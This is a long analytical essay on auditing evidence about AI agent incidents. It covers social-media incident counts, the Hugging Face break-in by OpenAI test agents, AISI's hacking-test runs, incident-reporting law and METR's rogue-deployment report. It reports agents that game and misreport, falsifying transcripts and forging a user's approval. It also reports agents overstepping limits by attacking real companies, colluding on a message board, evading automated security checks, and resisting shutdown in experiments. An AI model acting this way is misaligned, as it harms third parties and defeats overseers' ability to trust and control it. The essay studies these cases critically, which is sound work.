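| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | × 1.3 |
| Posts that passed pre-screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | × 1.7 |
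| Incidents | 65 | 319 | × 4.9 |

They also fitted a statistical model to the daily counts, which grew by about 47% a month. The model's published coefficient implies growth of about 27% a month after adjusting for the number of posts of both kinds. More discussion may therefore explain part of the growth, but probably not all of it. A constant rate of false alarms can't explain the rest. If Claude had wrongly passed the same share of posts throughout, its errors would have grown only 1.7-fold, making the growth in real incidents look smaller than it was.

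As with the AI Incident Database's yearly totals, nobody knows how much use grew, and the amount of talk about AI is at best a clue to the reporting probability. Suppose people ran 1 million agent sessions in the first month and 4.9 million in the last. If one session in 1,000 went badly wrong in both months, and users posted about 6.5% of those failures, the Observatory would find 65 incidents in the first month and about 319 in the last. General talk about AI could grow only 1.7-fold over the same period, because many people who complain about AI have never run an agent. Incidents per post would then nearly triple, even though agents failed and users posted failures at the same rates as before.

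Something like this is plausible. OpenClaw, a popular free framework for running agents, came out in November 2025, and the large AI companies released several models suited to agents during the same five months.

Dividing the number of incidents by the volume of discussion can also hide a real increase in misbehavior. If agents misbehave more often, people will talk about it more, and the adjustment will remove part of the change the analyst wants to measure. A single viral story can add hundreds of posts to the discussion but only one incident to the count.

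The July figure needs a comparison with March as well as June. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) treats July's count of just over 300 incidents as a record, but that is about 9.7 a day, compared with 10.0 a day in the last 32 days of the first report. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week* describes a monthly chart in the *Guardian* in which the count peaked in March, fell for a few months and then surged in July. June must have had only about five incidents a day. If only the agents' behaviour had changed, they would have become about twice as obedient by June and then lost the whole improvement within a month. A bad new model could cause such a reversal, but changes in press attention or in which products people were trying seem at least as likely to explain it.

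The OECD monitor then counted the news story about July's total as a separate incident, in an entry titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation for the rise predicts something that an auditor could check with the right data.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| People run more agents | Failures per session stay flat | Number of sessions per month |
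| Tasks get longer | Failures per session rise, but failures per action stay flat | Number of actions in each session |
| New products fail more | The rise is concentrated in a few products | Failures and sessions for each product and version |
| Press attention prompts posts | Users post about a larger share of failures, including old ones | Dates of the failures, and a survey of users |
| People post for effect | Many posts fall apart on inspection | Full transcripts for a random sample of posts |
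| Agents become more disobedient | Failures rise even on identical tasks | Old and new versions tested on the same tasks |

Several explanations could be true at once, and longer tasks are an easy one to overlook. An agent that takes 200 actions has ten times as many chances to break a rule as one that takes 20, so users would find it less reliable even if it was no worse at each step.

AI companies hold most of the data. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article that quotes the news site Axios, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Some of these episodes may come from internal tests, so their number isn't comparable with the Observatory's 1,600. But the companies can also count the sessions in which nothing went wrong, which nobody can do from posts on X. The Observatory wants the companies to monitor for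 serious incidents and disclose them.

An outside auditor could start estimating failure rates without the companies' help. According to Eastern Eye, software developers posted most of this year's cases, so she could recruit a few hundred developers and have them log every agent session for six months and record each failure, whether or not they would have posted about it. She could then calculate a failure rate for this group and estimate how many failures get posted on X. She wouldn't learn much about agents in hospitals or banks, where confidentiality may also keep employees from posting.

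### Washoe, Nim and the scheming machine

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the Observatory, had already criticised this field of research. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare claims about AI scheming with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. But they had raised her like a child, chose which feats to report and never calculated how often such combinations would occur by chance.

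The psychologist Herbert Terrace was at first enthusiastic about ape-language research and had his own chimpanzee, Nim. He then documented every interaction between Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was mostly a repeated demand for an orange. Funding for ape-language research collapsed after Terrace published.

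Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in studies of scheming. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and lied to him to get past a test meant to block bots. Fewer people know that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. Many experiments also lack a control condition. When a model given conflicting instructions sometimes resists being shut down, researchers may report a drive for self-preservation. Summerfield and colleagues suspect that a model given conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend would waver in the same way, which nobody would find alarming.

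Their paper predates the Observatory and deals mainly with laboratory work. One of the problems they describe doesn't apply to the Observatory, because nobody designed these situations to tempt an agent into misbehaving. The other problems remain. Users choose which sessions to post, and Claude then selects the posts that look most like scheming. Someone who searched millions of sessions would find some striking ones even if every failure were an accident.

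The wording of a summary can add a motive that the evidence doesn't establish. Several of the Observatory's summaries say that an agent "admitted" something. One coding agent presented made-up results as proof that a bug was fixed, then explained that it did so "so you'd stop being angry". The false results are evidence of a failure whatever the agent wrote afterwards, but its explanation is much weaker evidence, as is the apology in the invented dispute over a deleted database. Shaffer Shane and colleagues themselves advise extra caution about incidents that rest mainly on a model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its answer.

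### One authenticated case

Shaffer Shane and colleagues can reply that one authenticated case is enough to show that a behaviour occurs. They present their examples as real-world "proofs of existence" and don't claim to know how common the behaviour is.

The highest-scoring case, with 8 out of 9, is also unusually well documented. An agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a software library with about 130 million downloads a month. After a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later shared its standing instructions, which didn't explicitly call for such a post. An auditor would still want the logs, to check whether the owner had given further instructions. If the logs showed none, the case would establish that agents sometimes attack people outside contrived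 experiments.

Summerfield and colleagues anticipated this argument. They compare a single observation to one wrong call by a tennis player, who says a ball was out when it was in. The call proves that the player got it wrong, but only a pattern of calls can show whether he cheats. Similarly, one verified log proves that an agent deleted files after its user told it not to, but not that the agent was pursuing a goal of its own. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that poor comprehension might explain the worst data losses they found.

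Later evidence strengthens the case that agents overstep. Scientific American reports on tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents sometimes went beyond their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. This addresses a complaint by Summerfield and colleagues about a blackmail experiment in which the researchers closed off the model's other options. OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face, a real company, in July 2026.

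The institute's tests also have weaknesses. The institute had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to test the limits of what the agents could do, and some of the prompts were misconfigured. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the behaviour to an older problem in machine learning. An agent with a broad goal and access to real systems can exploit an ambiguity in its rules without any hidden agenda.

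Dismissing disobedient agents as an artefact of bad experiments is no longer reasonable. But the objection about motives and baselines still applies, and collecting more posts won't resolve it.

### Auditing a single post

According to the summary of one of the Observatory's published examples, Claude wrote a fake message approving the publication of a website, published the site, deleted files in the process and then claimed that the user had written the message.

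The incident is probably the one Gareth Dwyer describes in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, because he quotes the same message. Dwyer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run a private preview of an article and list its five worst typos. After it found five, a message appeared that called the typos intentional and ended "Please deploy", and Claude published the draft. When Dwyer challenged it, Claude answered "no that was your message!", then fixed the typos and published the article again. Dwyer says no real harm was done. That is hard to reconcile with the Observatory's mention of deleted files unless publishing the site routinely removes old ones, so an auditor should ask Dwyer whether it does.

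Dwyer's screenshot shows Claude attributing the message to him, but not where the message came from. In *Claude mixes up*, Dwyer (2026) suggests that a bug causes Claude to send itself messages and then take them for the user's. He also links to what he considers another user's case, which makes a hoax or a slip of memory less likely. The full transcript, with the label that the software attached to each message, would help to distinguish between four explanations.

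| Explanation | What the full transcript would contain |
|---|---|
| Dwyer sent the message | A record of his input |
| The software mislabelled Claude's words | The message in Claude's output, then in its later input under the user's label |
| Claude lost track of who had written what | The message under Claude's label throughout |
| Claude forged the approval to get its way | The message under Claude's label, perhaps with reasoning about needing permission |

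Claude's denial barely helps to choose between these explanations, even though it looks like the most damning part of the exchange. If the software had put the user's label on the message, Claude would have had good reason to think he wrote it. A deliberate forger would probably also say that he wrote it, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. The content of the message is slightly more useful, because it is hard to see what goal Claude could have served by publishing a draft full of typos that it had just pointed out.

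If the mislabelling explanation is correct, a mundane fault is more plausible than scheming, and under the Observatory's rules the post should score below 5 and not be counted. The failure would still be real, and it would be dangerous in an agent with access to anything more valuable than a blog.

The transcript might not distinguish confusion from forgery, because Claude's label would be on the message in both cases. To tell them apart, the auditor needs the kind of control condition Summerfield and colleagues ask for. She could give Dwyer's original request to Claude 100 times under a rule that publishing requires the user's approval, and 100 times without it. Confusion would be the better explanation if fake approvals appeared in about five of the 100 runs in each condition, but forgery would become much more plausible if they appeared only when Claude needed permission.

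She could recommend a repair before the results came in. If the software accepted approval only through a button outside the chat, no chat message could authorise publication, no matter who wrote it.

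## Investigating one incident: the Hugging Face attack

One full transcript might have settled what happened to Dwyer's article. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, by contrast, investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and their main difficulty was reading them.

### From a stuck agent to a break-in

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent gets software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. A program called the scorer then decides whether the agent has passed. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone.

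According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a stuck agent left a request for help where other agents could read it. Others replied, and the agents came to use the place as a message board. On 10 July one agent found working login details for Hugging Face accounts on the open internet. The next day agents broke into the company's servers, and over the following days they copied a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July.

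### Six days at OpenAI

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between late July and mid-August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

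The investigators and OpenAI agreed in advance on seven questions. These covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any attempts at concealment, collaboration between agents, and whether ExploitGym had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July.

The main evidence was the message board and the transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but they couldn't search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, and the investigators could state whether it had removed anything important.

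### Hoop tests and smoking guns

An investigator who wants to know why the agents attacked can use process tracing, which has names for the most useful kinds of evidence. In a hoop test, the investigator looks for a trace that would almost certainly exist if an explanation were true. For example, if a man committed a burglary in Leeds, he must have been there that night. Being in Paris would clear him, but being in Leeds is only weak evidence of guilt. A smoking gun is a trace that would be very unlikely if the explanation were false, such as the stolen watch in his drawer. Finding the watch is strong evidence against him, but not finding it does little to clear him because he could have sold it.

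Both tests are ways of using likelihood ratios. With invented probabilities, they change the odds of an explanation like this:

| | Hoop test | Smoking gun |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the trace if the explanation is true | 98% | 30% |
| Chance of the trace if it is false | 50% | 2% |
| Odds if the investigator finds the trace | × 2 | × 15 |
| Odds if she looks properly and doesn't find it | × 0.04 | × 0.7 |

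Few real traces are this clear-cut, and a trace can be a weak hoop test or a weak smoking gun. The investigator should write down what each explanation predicts before she looks at the evidence.

### Stealing answers or studying the scorer

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Fortune (2026), by contrast, wrote in late July that the agents had been looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass ExploitGym. In September Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, still described the attack as essentially an effort to steal the answers.

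Investigators could hardly have distinguished between these motives using Hugging Face's own records. An agent would open datasets of earlier test runs whether it was looking for answers or trying to find out how the scorer had judged those runs, so the likelihood ratio of that behaviour is close to one. The evidence for telling the motives apart was in OpenAI's transcripts and on the message board.

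The hypothesis that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal flags fails a hoop test, because it requires that they lacked the flags when they attacked, and they didn't. Within hours of the board's first message, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, and one of them had checked the method against a real flag. The break-in came about two days later.

An "answer" could also be a working exploit for the flaw named in the task, which the agents could have copied. This version of the explanation requires them to have thought such an exploit existed. Many were already confident that their task was impossible, and they may well have been right, since ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. But other agents hoped to find a solution, so this explanation could still apply to them.

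The scorer explanation has its own hoop test. It fails unless the agents believed that a correct flag wasn't enough to pass. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and took it to mean that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag by another route. OpenAI quotes a message on the board that called capturing the flag "NECESSARY NOT SUFFICIENT". By 10 July, before the break-in, most messages were about getting around this supposed check.

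The closest thing to a smoking gun is that several agents risked their own runs, or ended them early, so that the others could learn what the scorer did after an agent submitted its work. An agent seeking only the answer to its own task would be unlikely to do that. This behavior is also better evidence than the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect why they acted.

They show what the group was working on but don't directly explain the attack on Hugging Face. The best evidence about the attack is an order in which PHASEONE[big], one of the board's main coordinating agents, told others to search Hugging Face's network for a connection to the machines that ran ExploitGym's target software. Such a connection would have helped them tamper with the test but wouldn't have given them an answer. When the search found nothing, the coordinator seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face, but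 its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

However, the agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers had reasoned that it "Could retrieve prior agents' hidden logs for exact task", which sounds more like a search for a solution.

Wijk and colleagues also had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The second group is ambiguous because another agent's transcript can reveal either a solution or how the scorer treated it.

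In its account, published the same day, OpenAI still calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. But it also says that most agents already had the correct flag, and that in many cases their beliefs about the scorer kept them attacking Hugging Face. The two accounts are compatible if the motives were mixed. The evidence rules out simple flag theft as the explanation and makes beliefs about the scorer the likelier main motive, but a substantial minority of agents may have been looking for solutions.

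The best remedy depends on why the agents attacked. Securing the answers would have done little to stop agents that already had them. OpenAI's actual scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks without attacking anyone. Explaining the scoring clearly might have removed one reason to attack, but it would also have made cheating easier. Giving agents an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible seems a better remedy, and OpenAI says it is now training its models to do this.

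### Samples inside a case

Before relying on the transcripts, the investigators had to find out how many were missing. OpenAI had assembled the first roughly 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. During their second visit, Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those. A more thorough search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the process on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

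OpenAI had earlier declined to collect a more complete set because it would have taken too long. After seeing these results, it handed over 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators drew a new sample of 100 messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and identified the probable author, or the author of the script responsible, for six more. (The rows of their table add up to 101, so one message may appear twice.)

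If 99 of the 100 messages came from agents in the new set, the 95% interval for the share among all messages is 94.6% to 99.8%. Wijk and colleagues say "well over 95%", which is slightly stronger than the sample alone justifies, but the improvement on 30% is beyond doubt. They put the share of recorded activity at a bit over 90%, because many transcripts had gaps or ended early.

The larger set changed the investigators' account of what happened as well as the totals. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but now learned that it was part of an agent's name. They also discovered that agents had falsified some of the transcripts. This was one of the inquiry's most important findings, and a check of 100 messages had led to it.

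A second sample measured the influence of the coordinator PHASEONE[big]. Of 30 randomly chosen runs, nine had received an assignment from it, either directly or through other agents. The 95% interval for that 30% share is roughly 17% to 48%, or about 200 to 575 of the 1,200 agents on the board. The sample is enough to reject the idea that the coordinator directed only a handful of agents, or nearly all of them. It doesn't show how many agents carried out their assignments.

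This interval is valid even though the agents influenced one another. The investigators wanted to describe a fixed set of past runs, which only required choosing the 30 runs at random.

About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board (58%) joined the attack, but that doesn't necessarily mean another agent would have a 58% chance of attacking a company. Hundreds joined within hours of one agent's discovery, and if that agent had failed, the number might have been close to zero. For forecasting future attacks, the 1,200 runs are therefore closer to a single observation than to 1,200 independent ones.

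OpenAI identified 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This supports the view that agents turned to the board because their tasks were hopeless. But agents with hopeless tasks may also have run for longer, giving them more time to find the board. An auditor would want to compare agents that had run for the same length of time on solvable and unsolvable tasks.

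### Altered records and an unreliable reader

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, agents had falsified actions or results. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer. The investigators also searched for agents that had manipulated their written reasoning and found none. But 7% is a minimum, because investigators are less likely to find better forgeries.

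As a rough bound, suppose that 7% of the 100 classified agents also had falsified transcripts, and that all of those transcripts wrongly pointed to the scorer. The count of main motives would change from 60 against 30 to 53 against 37, so the conclusion about motive would still hold. The two motives would tie only if 15 transcripts were misleading in this way.

Errors in reading the transcripts could more easily affect that number. Wijk and colleagues had six days, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for deception during the first visit missed the falsified records.

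GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description, and the model's analysis didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out.

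They hadn't had time to inspect the classification of motives in detail. A person could check the model's labels by reading 30 of those 100 transcripts, chosen at random, and recording a motive for each without seeing the label. Comparing the two would show whether the labels were good enough. This would be slow with transcripts of this length, but it would need far fewer people than reading all 1,300.

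The investigators couldn't replay the attack either. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and said its own researchers had no access to it. So nobody could test whether an agent would have stopped if, for instance, the board had contained a message forbidding the attack.

### Independence on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI, the company under investigation, set the dates, agreed the questions and had the final say over what non-public information could be published. These terms kept some of the most awkward matters out of the inquiry. Wijk and colleagues were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident or its planned repairs, and they did not examine how agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems between 13 and 19 July.

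Reviewing how OpenAI handled earlier warnings was therefore left to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, based on the company's technical report, that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but outsiders can't tell whether the account is complete, because Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to check it.

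The right to remove information also affected the evidence readers can see. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI, citing its intellectual property, limited the published version to 30 direct quotations, so the investigators had to paraphrase other passages. Readers cannot check whether those paraphrases interpret the original passages correctly.

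METR's need for future access created a subtler pressure. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh experience might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators again, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

Wijk and colleagues at METR say the terms didn't change their substantive conclusions, and that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond what the report notes. They also argue that the inquiry sets a strong precedent, because OpenAI let outsiders in while its own investigation was still under way and gave them more data when they asked.

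The search for missing transcripts supports METR on this point, because an investigator who only wanted to please OpenAI wouldn't have shown that the company's first selection left out most of the activity. The report's findings about the agents therefore deserve considerable trust. The critics' case is much stronger on OpenAI's own conduct, which the agreement prevented the investigators from examining. GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* also concludes that the limited scope of such inquiries left important questions unanswered.

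### From one incident to 122 test runs

Investigating one case can show a tester what to look for in others. In late July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual network traffic during one of its own hacking tests. An agent had been trying to get the maintainer of a real software project to accept its code. AISI then reviewed every run of the test and reported that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of the 122 runs. All the attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

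The institute knew how many times it had run the test, and it checked all the runs for misconduct, not just the one that had attracted attention. It found misconduct in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14% if the runs were independent. Counting the 19 actions instead would exaggerate the evidence, because several came from the same run.

The 8.2% figure is an average over seven models, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Suppose, for illustration, that the runs were split about evenly among the models and that Mythos 5 produced nine of the ten bad runs.

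| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 17 | 9 | 53% |
| The other six models | 105 | 1 | 1% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

In that case 8% would describe none of the models well. The institute could also have halved the figure by testing the well-behaved models more often. An auditor who wants to know about Mythos 5 needs the number of runs for that model, and also the number for each task. The institute described one task in its announcement but two in its technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). If all the trouble came from one of them, the rate for that task would be higher than the average.

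The settings matter at least as much. The institute had switched off some of the developers' safeguards, deliberately given the agents internet access, and not told them explicitly what they were forbidden to do online, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. People rarely use these models at work under all three conditions.

After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of the public version of ChatGPT. The same reduction may not apply to the institute's test or to Mythos 5. If it did, 8.2% would become about 0.08%, and a tester would need roughly 1,200 runs to expect one failure.

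So the institute's count is a sound estimate for those models under those conditions, and would be a good baseline for a repeat. If the institute ran the test another 122 times with the same mix of models, changing only the instructions to tell agents which systems were off limits, a large fall in the rate would show that the missing prohibition had mattered.

### Looking for root causes

Wijk and colleagues could explain much of what the agents were trying to do, but not why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it. A METR proposal for such investigations, published in July, covered three questions that the Hugging Face inquiry left out: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and what would correct it.

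Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes of an agent's failure into system factors (such as its training), contextual factors (such as its task and tools), and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding an instruction). Applying this scheme to the July attack separates what investigators already know from what they would still have to test.

| Kind of factor | Evidence so far | What a fuller inquiry would add |
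|---|---|---|
| System | OpenAI says that complex cheating and unauthorised messaging became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model | Outside access to the training records, and comparison models trained without the suspected causes |
| Context | Agents had impossible tasks, long running times and pressure from other agents | Repeats of the test that change one of these at a time |
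| Cognition | Agents misunderstood the scorer, and some treated another agent's message as permission | Tests in which agents know how the scoring works, or know that other agents can't authorise anything |

OpenAI's explanation of the system factors is that training rewarded some of the cheating, and that models that had learned to cooperate in approved settings began cooperating in forbidden ones. This is plausible, but the published evidence consists mainly of trends within training, and many other things change as a model trains. If a comparison model trained without rewards for cheating still broke out as often, the explanation would be much weaker.

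The contextual factors are easier to test because nobody has to train a new model. Investigators could give some agents solvable tasks and others impossible ones, with and without a message board, in an environment isolated from the real internet. They would need the research model. OpenAI has encrypted it but has not announced deleting it, so the experiment may still be possible.

Ezell and colleagues also specify what developers should keep for investigators, including activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent could use. OpenAI had kept enough to reconstruct most of the attack. However, rebuilding the service behind an earlier message board on 6 July had erased the messages there, so the record of the agents' first attempts to organise themselves is incomplete.

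### Why no law required an inquiry

After a fatal crash involving a driverless car, the National Transportation Safety Board can open an investigation without the company's invitation. No comparable body was required to investigate the Hugging Face attack. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report certain incidents, but a state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

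The law recognises four kinds of incident, and the legal research group LawAI explains that three clearly didn't apply. The law sets a very high bar for catastrophic harm, and one of its measures is a billion dollars in damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer. This counts only if the model does it to get around controls or monitoring, it happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

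LawAI thinks the attack may have met one or more of these conditions, but finds it much less clear that the category applies. In their investigation, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks, including OpenAI's, but very rarely about hiding from people. ExploitGym was designed to test agents on hacking assigned targets, so it is hard to describe as a test meant to provoke deception of OpenAI. Whether the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe is a matter of judgement, and the law gives developers enough discretion to decide that it didn't.

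Even a reportable incident wouldn't automatically have led to an outside inquiry. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped this and other provisions to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* questions how far the AI Act requires such reports. GovAI adds that the European rules don't require an independent investigation or require lessons to be routinely shared with other developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for a report, while California and the EU's code of practice vary the deadline by severity. These deadlines are of little use when an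 event falls outside the definition of an incident.

GovAI's brief, published on 18 September 2026, recommends that governments widen that definition to include near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. With both changes, the law would cover an agent that broke out of a test and was stopped before it reached another company. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) had already defined incidents to include events that could have caused harm but didn't.

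The brief also calls for compulsory independent investigations of serious cases, better ways to identify which agent did what, and rules on the data that developers must preserve. Developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they had made them. GovAI suggests testing legal protection for companies that come forward, to encourage early and frank reports. This addresses the fear of lawsuits that McGregor describes, but broad protection could make it harder for victims to get compensation.

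When deciding what to publish, METR had to consider whether a report that embarrassed OpenAI would make other companies less willing to let it in. Compulsory investigations would also remove this concern, because investigators would have a legal right of entry.

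## Combining unlike evidence in METR's Frontier Risk Report

A few months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta let METR assess the AI agents they were using internally. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission, and how well such a deployment could withstand the company's efforts to find it and shut it down. METR published its findings in May 2026 in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

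METR used incidents, test scores, information from the companies and the results of a red-team exercise to support different parts of a single argument, without merging them into one dataset. It had no list of past rogue deployments from which to calculate a rate.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how the company used and monitored agents. METR organised the evidence under means (what harmful things agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards).

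METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists, as evidence of agents' means, six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks (one was to hack METR's infrastructure), information from the companies and public accounts of agents at work. When progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent's reactions.

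80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes two tests of that weakness. Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible, and in four runs it made nothing. David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model, listed 16 attack strategies that would work there and 16 that wouldn't. Anthropic's best internal models were barely better than chance at telling the two groups apart.

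Neither result is precise. A model that makes no money in four runs might still make some in about half of all runs, and a score of 16 out of 32 is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Averaging dollars with correct answers would also make no sense. But both results suggest poor strategic judgement, and if they are misleading, they would be so for different reasons, so together they are more convincing than either alone.

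To assess motive, METR used its catalogue of incidents, the incentives that training creates, the companies' own red-teaming, and experiments with "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. It gave little weight to benchmarks that measure a model's inclination to misbehave. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

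Cheating on a task is very different from running a secret operation, but 80,000 Hours suggests that one could lead to the other, because agents often work under a limit on computing power and might take more of it to finish the task. In one test, Opus 4.6 was supposed to use an older model through an account that had no credit left, so it searched online for a free model and used that instead. This makes a small, temporary rogue deployment plausible, but an agent whose only goal is to pass a test has little reason to keep one going afterwards. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

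On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could fail.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. A rogue deployment requires all three, so a lack of means is enough to rule out a robust one. The conclusion about robustness therefore depends on the evidence that agents are poor at strategy and stealth, and METR expected possible rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The Hugging Face attack fits that expectation, although OpenAI had launched those agents itself.

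The alarming half is harder to weigh because METR didn't attach probabilities to the three parts. If a reader gives each part 80% and the parts are independent, the chance that all three hold is 51%. If they are not independent, it could be from 40% to 80%. A more capable agent would find more gaps in the safeguards, so means and opportunity are probably positively correlated, and 51% may be too low.

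### The 44 incidents

The catalogue behind the motive argument has 44 incidents. METR included only incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention, and left out tests designed to elicit misaligned behaviour. That exclusion answers one of the objections that Summerfield and colleagues raised against research on scheming.

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's capability tests on models that the companies shared | 18 |
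| Anthropic's system cards (its published reports on its models) | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared incidents anonymously | 2 |

Each incident has two scores. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception measures what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) describes a case from the report in which an internal OpenAI model was told to use a particular piece of software. The model ignored the instruction, which is overreach, and added code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its answer, which is deception.

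METR sorts each score into one of four tiers according to how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier is for agents that stay within the task's bounds, and the highest is for agents that resist an active human investigation or an attempt to shut them down. Claude Opus 4.7 then placed each incident within its tier. Seven of the incidents involved Opus 4.7 itself, so a sceptic might want a person or another company's model to regrade those, which is possible because METR published its rubric and prompts.

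Twenty-five of the incidents show both overreach and deception. In five, the agent's actions could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs.

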